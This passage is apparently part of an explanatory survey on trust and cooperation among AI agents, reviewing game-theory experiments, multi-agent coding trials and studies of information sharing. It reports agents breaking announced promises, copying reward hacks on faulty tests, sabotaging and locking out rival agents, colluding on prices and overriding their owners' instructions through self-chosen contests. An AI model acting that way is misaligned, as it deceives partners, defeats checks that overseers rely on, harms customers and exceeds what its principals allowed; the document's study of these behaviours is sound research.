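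Whether agents should accept an enforcer depends on how likely it is to abuse its power and whether they can dismiss it. Suppose a group of agents expect to deal with each other for ten rounds. Without an enforcer, they defect and each gets 1 per round. An honest enforcer would keep them cooperating for a fee of 0.2 each, leaving each with 1.8 per round. An abusive one would take everything. If the agents could never dismiss the enforcer, they should accept one only if they think the chance of abuse is below 44%. Being able to dismiss it after one bad round would raise that threshold to 89%.

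An enforcer that the agents can dismiss also has a reason to behave. In this example, it earns 2 per round in fees and could seize 20 by betraying everyone at once. If the agents would then dismiss it for good, betrayal earns it more unless the chance of another round is at least 90%. A fee of 0.5 per agent would lower this threshold to 75%, but each agent would keep only 1.5. However, an enforcer strong enough to punish any agent may also be strong enough to resist dismissal.

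An AI Leviathan would raise the same problem for people, who might depend on it without having any power over it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* lists concentration of power, collusion and system-wide failure among the risks of a Leviathan. The textbook chapter *Cooperation* warns that people could lose control unless their relationship with the Leviathan is transparent and benefits both sides. The dishonest host was easy to catch because the researchers had written its script, an advantage that people relying on a Leviathan for information about other AI systems would not have.

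## What do language models do in controlled games of trust?

In the experiments with fines and bribes, one party had the power to punish the others. Researchers have also had language models play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games as equals, sometimes under arrangements the players choose themselves. The researchers set the payoffs, so they know exactly what each player gains by cheating.

### Early experiments

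The first results differed sharply. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than people usually do. GPT-4 was far less forgiving in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), which paired it with a scripted player that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection.

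When the researchers added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round. When they instead told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable response to a partner that never retaliates. Its harshness therefore did not come from misunderstanding the partner.

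GPT-4 did worse when the players had to coordinate. In one game, both players earned points only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. The scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, and GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern. It did better when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Later models seem more flexible. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as tit for tat and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. People were still better at adapting to changes in the game's environment.

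### CoopEval's comparison of mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. They told every model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions from four games:

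- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the delivery agents' game.
- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute 1 point to a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from its own contribution.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.
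- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, players had an 80% chance of another round with the same partner and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier opponents had behaved, which helps a player tell whether the partner had cheated or had punished a cheat.

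The table gives average results on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
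| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated in about half of its decisions in most games, and the other models gained from its cooperation.

In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if another round is likely enough. The chance has to be at least 25% in the traveler's dilemma and 62.5% in the trust game, and it was 80% in both. The models still cooperated much less in the traveler's dilemma, where the threshold is lower, so the threshold does not explain the difference between the games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut their partner in the first round of the traveler's dilemma. Some models may fail to find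 a cooperative strategy in a less familiar game, even when it would earn them more.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which nobody gains by letting a partner down, and the ranking of mechanisms was almost reversed. Players averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with the simpler reputation records, 4.79 with repetition and 4.33 with contracts, against 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they complicated a simple game. When players need only confidence in each other, a record of past conduct may help more than a contract.

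### Why contracts and mediators did well

In CoopEval, a mediator moves for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that every player can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by staying out. If the partner stays out, the mediator defects on behalf of the player that delegated, so the partner can't exploit that player. A contract attaches a payment or charge to each action and takes effect only if every player signs.

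The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the mediators' plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to the mediator. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to delegate, which lowered the average for mediators.

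Some contracts also moved points from one player to another. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78. These figures varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. Models often considered whether they could trust their partner when the mechanism was repetition or reputation but, as the theory predicts, hardly ever when it was a mediator or a contract. Under every mechanism, the most common justification was the model's own payoff.

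Players in CoopEval could refuse to sign contracts or delegate to mediators, so they were enforcing agreements by consent, and the results do not show that coercion works better than trust. Enforcement was also free and never failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, players averaged 1.84 points with contracts and 1.77 with repetition, so charging more than 0.07 points per round for enforcement would have made repetition the better arrangement. In the public goods game, contracts would have kept their lead until the charge reached about 0.27 points.

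### What happens when successful models spread

People may stop using agents that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues therefore simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six models, in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection displaced the more cooperative models and lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it rose to 1.00.

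Selection had opposite effects because the mechanisms change which behaviour earns the most. Defection earns the most in a single round, but when the game is repeated, a model that provokes its partners into lasting defection earns less than each of two models that cooperate with each other. Such a model becomes rarer, so cooperative models meet more cooperative partners and earn even more.

The simulation has two weaknesses as a forecast. It selects among six fixed models, so no new kind of cheating can appear. It can also end with a population of near-copies. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, only the reasoning version of Gemini earned the full 5 points at the end, which implies that it had displaced almost all the others. Some of the rise in cooperation may come from one model cooperating with copies of itself, which is weak evidence about agents from different developers.

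### Why studies disagree about reputation

Reputation worked poorly in CoopEval, in ways that the theory does not predict. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated less when more rounds were likely, although a good reputation should then be more valuable. With the simpler records, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

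*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. In its main game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, and no pair meets twice. The recipient can then send everyone a message about how the donor behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The researchers told the agents to maximize their own long-term payoff. The table shows how often each model helped when the game had no fixed end.

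| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning models responded to incentives much as game theory predicts. They generally helped more when future rounds counted for more, and mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping in those games although it brought them no advantage.

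Across the studies, most self-interested models defect when their conduct doesn't affect later rewards. The results on reputation differ, probably for several reasons. CoopEval gave players raw lists of past moves, so each player had to decide whether an old defection was cheating or a justified punishment. The gossip messages included a judgement, and players could tell from the scale of tones what counted as approval.

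Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with worded messages. A shared norm therefore made a large difference in otherwise similar games.

The mix of players may matter too. Zhu and colleagues tested one model at a time, while CoopEval's players met other models, and a few defectors could damage the records of everyone they played. The two studies also used mostly different models. Future rounds counted for more in the gossip games, with a weight of 0.99 compared with 0.8 in CoopEval, but this is a less likely cause because CoopEval's players cooperated less when the future counted for more.

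Gossip also worked when some agents lied. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of misconduct. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they could compare the accusations with their own experience.

### A partner's reputation against its conduct

In a third approach, the experimenter describes the partner to the model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Before each game, they told the model that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. The partner then followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one.

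The models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and in 42% with those described as competitive. How the partner actually behaved mattered far more than the description. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and in 18% with extortionate ones. By resisting extortion, they probably gave up points, as people did in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues.

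The models knew when the game would end, so the last round shows what they do when betrayal can't be punished later. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but only sometimes if the partner had a bad one. GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation therefore seems to have depended on the prospect of further rounds, while Claude's did not.

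Claude's cooperation in the last round is less clearly a sign of trust. It left Claude open to a loss, but Claude may have been reciprocating its partner's earlier cooperation rather than predicting what the partner would do next. In CoopEval, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly defected when it was told to maximize its points and played a single round with a stranger. The different instructions, the 19 cooperative rounds before the last one, or both could explain the difference. If a model is known to always cooperate in the last round, a partner can also exploit it by defecting then.

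### How trust breaks and recovers

Most of the models in Chen's escape game learned to check a reliable teammate less. In some games, Chen had the teammate give wrong answers to see whether the models would become more careful. The table compares the number of checks per game and excludes the games in which the teammate was wrong.

| Model | No memory of past games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
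|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

After a teammate made one early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as often as if it had no memory, even though the teammate then got ten games right. The same mistake did not change how often Claude Sonnet checked, and Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 fell in between. When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed in two, Opus made 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet made 2.9, so the teammate's good record did not prevent renewed checking.

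Models also differed in whom they checked. After the early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had made it, compared with 7% when it had no memory. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team.

The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When the teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the teammate failed in the first and fifth games, the share was only 24%, although the last failure was more recent. Sonnet made about the same total number of checks in both cases.

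Checking reduced what the agents earned. Each agent began a game with 4 coins and, if it escaped, kept those it had not spent. GPT-5.1 did best in every condition, averaging between 2.6 and 3.8 coins. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, averaging 0.7 to 1.2. When Gemini's teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths happened because nobody submitted a password in time.

These figures give some idea of how much agents can lose by guarding against a partner they could trust, but the game favours trust because it penalises delay heavily. Flash's caution might have been more useful against a partner that profited from errors. Chen also ran each condition only five or ten times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

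### Promises that nobody enforces

Agents that cannot sign a contract can still tell each other what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and chose its actual move after seeing all the announcements. The agents then learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

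How often agents broke their word depended on the game. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 97% of the time in one game and 15% in another. The rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans.

Most of the losses occurred in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each gains by ordering the expensive meal because the others pay most of the extra cost. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, so each agent got 2. Llama groups broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, so each agent got 2.99. Agents can therefore cooperate well even when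 they often break their announcements.

In mixed groups, a single Llama agent scored far below the others. It averaged 0.82 points among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. When the others said they would order the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Judging by the payoffs, this happened in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude. The gap persisted over ten rounds. Llama did worse when it announced last, because it acted on what it had heard.

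Claude and GPT-5.2 neither exploited each other nor cooperated. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced and ordered the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but each still got 2 points. The models came to treat each other's announcements as reliable but still did not risk a loss by ordering the cheap meal, so these ratings do not measure trust as defined at the outset.

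The prompts may have encouraged lying. Each agent had to state separately what it planned to do and what it planned to say, which suggests that the answers could differ. The prompts also described the final choice as private, although the whole group learned of it after the round. The experiment shows that models will break their announced plans under these conditions, but agents that negotiate for real customers may do so at different rates.

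### Familiar games and assigned goals

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma without naming it and gave the moves neutral labels, but Gemini still wrote that it was "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before it defected. A model that recognizes a game may make the move textbooks recommend but act differently in a business dispute with similar incentives.

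De Melo and colleagues used a game in which cooperation earns more whatever the partner does to test for superficial play. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often to match the partner. The study's three newer models cooperated every time. Results from older models may therefore reflect confusion about the payoffs as much as any attitude to cooperation.

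The stakes were also imaginary. GPT-4 was equally unforgiving whether Akata and colleagues described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, but it could not spend any of them. None of these studies offered an agent anything it could use for other goals, such as lasting control of computing power. They therefore cannot show whether a model that is honest for 2 points would stay honest if one betrayal gained it much more than all its later dealings.

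Finally, the researchers often assigned the goal whose effects they measured. CoopEval told models to maximize their own points, so widespread defection without a mechanism mainly shows that they can follow this instruction. That helps predict how agents will act when their owners want them to be selfish, but it is weaker evidence of how they would act if they had their own goals or if their owners also cared about the other side. Conflicts over shared software, in which agents have ordinary tasks and no payoff table, come closer to such cases.

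## Does sharing information let AI agents achieve more together?

The case for trust assumes that agents achieve more when they share what they know than when they work separately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this with groups of up to 80 agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

### What a shared forum adds

In one trial, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own machine, and all of them had the same instructions and shared a forum. They chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a part of the code that the researchers had chosen. The table shows the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model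 reads and writes, measure how much work the agents did.

| | Agents sharing a forum | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The sharing agents appeared three times as efficient, but the researchers had confined the other agents to the core code, and about half of the flaws the sharing agents found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search, which agents working alone could also have been given.

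The agents sharing a forum and the agents working separately found only 12 flaws in common, so Anthropic regards the two methods as largely complementary. However, those 12 were more than half of what the separate agents found. The agents on the forum also built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this approach will eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

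Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested sharing more directly by giving the same tasks to teams of ten agents that shared a forum and to groups of ten agents that worked alone. Both had 12 hours, and the researchers compared each team's result with the best result from the ten separate agents. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The teams did better on 8 of 12 tasks. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52 points out of 100, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69, and a team averaged 79.

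Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the best of ten separate teams of ten scored 8–30% higher. On two of these tasks, the large team also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Ten separate teams have ten chances to produce an unusually good result, and earlier research suggests that large groups tend to settle on one approach too soon. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent could get much of the benefit of sharing from a few partners without needing to trust everyone.

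Sharing also helps more when agents can recognize a right answer. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), teams averaged 66.7% on five sets of mathematics and physics problems, while their strongest member averaged 58.7% when given the same computing power as the whole team. Across eight sets of problems, the teams' advantage over their strongest member correlated strongly (0.90) with how easily they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

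These results are limited evidence about trust because the agents' work was easy to check. Anthropic had an agent judge each flaw, and Wang and colleagues chose tasks that software could score. With checks like these, an agent can use a partner's idea without relying on the partner's honesty.

### When agents depend on each other's work

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't hinder the others, so Anthropic also tried a project in which the parts had to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Agents proposed changes, which then had to be merged into a shared version of the code.

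Groups of 80 agents based on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned those that did. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts mainly by working separately, with the typical agent writing almost everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed most of their changes while also sharing files widely. All the games the agents built were bad, and it made little difference whether the researchers prescribed roles or appointed one agent as chief executive.

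Agents that feared each other might also divide the work so that none depended on another. These agents had no reason to fear each other, but they still gave up whatever they could have gained by building on each other's code.

Agents that work for different people face a harder version of this problem. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 pairs of requests for changes to the same software. A good programmer could satisfy both requests in each pair, but two people working separately would probably produce incompatible code. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

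| | One agent with both requests | Two agents, each unaware of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that compete for the same code | 62% | 16% |
| Requests that must work together | 86% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other did not help much, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but some read their messages late or never, and others agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Neither agent gained from the failure, so this was miscoordination rather than betrayal.

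Some models do not share information even when they lose nothing by sharing and their instructions call for it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a game where each needed information the others held, and told every copy to maximize the group's total revenue. A copy that answered a request lost nothing, but earned no revenue for itself. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

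To find the cause, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. So o3 could do the task but did not reliably pass on what it knew. A 10% bonus for truthful sharing greatly improved the models that had held information back. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

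### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that share information also have to judge what they receive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

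A second experiment tested the opposite skill. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as hiring or buying property, and chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members also knew facts that should have changed the group's mind. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

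Human groups have the same weakness. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies found that people mostly discuss what everyone already knows and often overlook decisive facts that only one member has.

When one member of a group knows a relevant fact, the group can still fail because that member does not mention it or because the others do not act on it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that these are separate problems for groups of AI agents. It also cites an experiment in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information without improving their decisions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) predicts that discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if agents do not hide their disagreement too often. Language models hid their disagreement more when they were instructed to conform.

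An agent that trusted its peers more would do better in the second experiment but worse in the first. Suppose an agent often hears a report from one peer that contradicts everything else it has heard, and half of these reports are lies. If the agent believes 80% of them regardless of source, it judges 80% of the true reports and 20% of the lies correctly, or half of the total. If it believes only 20%, it is still right half the time. It can improve only by learning to distinguish true reports from lies.

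Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that it is better than other models at making this distinction, not just more or less trusting. Anthropic points out that institutions also help people do this. Courts, for example, discount testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome but protect a witness who contradicts all the others. AI agents mostly lack such institutions, and an agent that nobody remembers has no reputation to lose by lying.

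### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that can learn useful methods from its peers can also learn bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass all of them. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

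In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. The table shows how often agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. The rows come from several experiments whose instructions differed somewhat, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
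| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 21% |

Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because the record shows them a method that works. Both explanations have some support. Agents copied cheats much more often when the record marked them as accepted, but many also copied cheats marked as rejected.

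Cheating could also start without an example. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, individual agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The habit therefore seems to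 depend on what an agent can currently see.

Cutting agents off from each other would stop this contagion, but it would also stop the warnings. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied an unlabelled cheat without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that systems run hidden tests before they mark any work as accepted, and that warnings reach the team before then.

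Openness did not have this effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may reflect how Anthropic trained it, though Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

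### Why agents share

Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared information unprompted in July 2026 to help each other cheat on a test. Some set back their own tasks by doing so. An agent that gives something up for its peers may trust them, but it could also have other reasons.

The agents may simply have been alike. Anderson (2026) warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy of a model begins to misbehave in some situation, others are likely to follow. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. But similarity does not ensure cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Similarity also reduces the value of sharing information, because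 copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

A common aim may be more important, because agents that all want the highest total payoff have no temptation to defect. The agents that searched for software flaws had identical instructions. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions in other trials, many sabotaged each other. But a common aim and a common model are not always enough. The agents that Yadav and colleagues studied had both, and some models still withheld information.

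Training could explain the difference. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that its agents learned to defer to others partly because it had trained them as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. The forum post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that this is probably not enough, because a subagent that submits no answer has no score of its own to give up. The post suggests that OpenAI also rewarded agents for their group's combined results. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the group's number of correct answers. If one gives up a correct answer and its findings let two others succeed, every agent's reward rises by 1, including its own.

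OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to communicate on the same task, but the post's claim that they share a reward is a guess. A commenter offers the simpler explanation that agents have learned to follow instructions from their surroundings, so they will sacrifice their own scores when another agent tells them to. Agents should make sacrifices when they think the group will benefit if the post is right, or when others press them to if the commenter is. The commenter finds examples of both in the investigators' report.

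Neither habit would be safe with a partner that has different goals. An agent that follows its peers' instructions would be easy to exploit, and one that expects to share in the group's success might help a partner that intends to keep everything.

The agents in these cases had little or nothing to gain by betraying each other, so none of the cases shows trust between rivals. A pricing game in Anthropic's study comes closer. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to send messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each seller could gain by undercutting the others, but they would see its new price and could cut their own. The prospect of retaliation may therefore explain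 the sellers' restraint without any trust. Their restraint was also collusion, because customers would pay higher prices as a result.

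## What do AI agents do when their goals conflict?

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could all profit by keeping prices high, but in another trial from the same study, at most one agent could carry out its instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert a Python program on a shared machine to another programming language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic modelled the trial on behaviour it had seen in real use, gave the agents four hours, and ran 120 episodes for each model.

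### From sabotage to truce

With every model, the agents soon decided that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised some of their own code as another agent's work. The misunderstanding resembles the security dilemma, because installing one version of the program displaced the others, which made an agent that was only following its instructions look like an attacker.

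Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one agent refused to go on, or all three accepted a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that made peace had often realized that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

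Some truces between Mythos agents came after one of them had won by force. The winner then gave up its control, which left it open to renewed sabotage. Such a truce is closer to trust than one between agents that have tried and failed to beat each other. The winner may also have been considering the people involved. One Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable.

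Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly. A truce may come too late if the winner has already done something irreversible.

It is also unclear why Mythos 5 made peace so often. A reader who posted Anthropic's study on the forum LessWrong could not tell whether this behaviour had emerged on its own or Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate. If Anthropic did train it to cooperate, other developers' models may behave differently. Each model also faced only copies of itself, so the trial does not show whether Mythos 5 could make peace with a different model, or whether that model would exploit it.

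### Contests in place of fighting

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest comparing how well the program performed in each language. The losers let the winner take over the code, though nothing forced them to accept the result.

The contest was less neutral than it looked. The agent programming in Rust proposed an objective test partly because "Rust likely wins such a bake-off", and it reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured it.

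Suppose each agent's owner values a working program in the language they chose at 10, one in another language at 4, and an unusable program at 0. A fair contest is worth 6 to each owner on average. If Rust has an 80% chance of winning and the other two languages have 10% each, the contest is worth 8.8 to Rust's owner and 4.6 to each of the others. All three owners still do better than in an endless conflict, so even a biased contest can be a reasonable deal.

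But the owners did not choose the contest, and they might not have cared most about performance. An owner might have asked for the language Go because its staff know no other. A program in another language might then be worth 0 to that owner, and the biased contest only 1. When agents stop and call in a person, the owners can still decide for themselves. Agents that hold a contest may end the conflict sooner, but they abandon some owners' instructions without asking them.

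### One agent for each user

Agents that serve different users can do badly even without sabotage. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings where users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. The table gives results for teams that could communicate, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

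| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

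Much of the loss came from inaction and poor timing. When the group sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the personal-assistant setting, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

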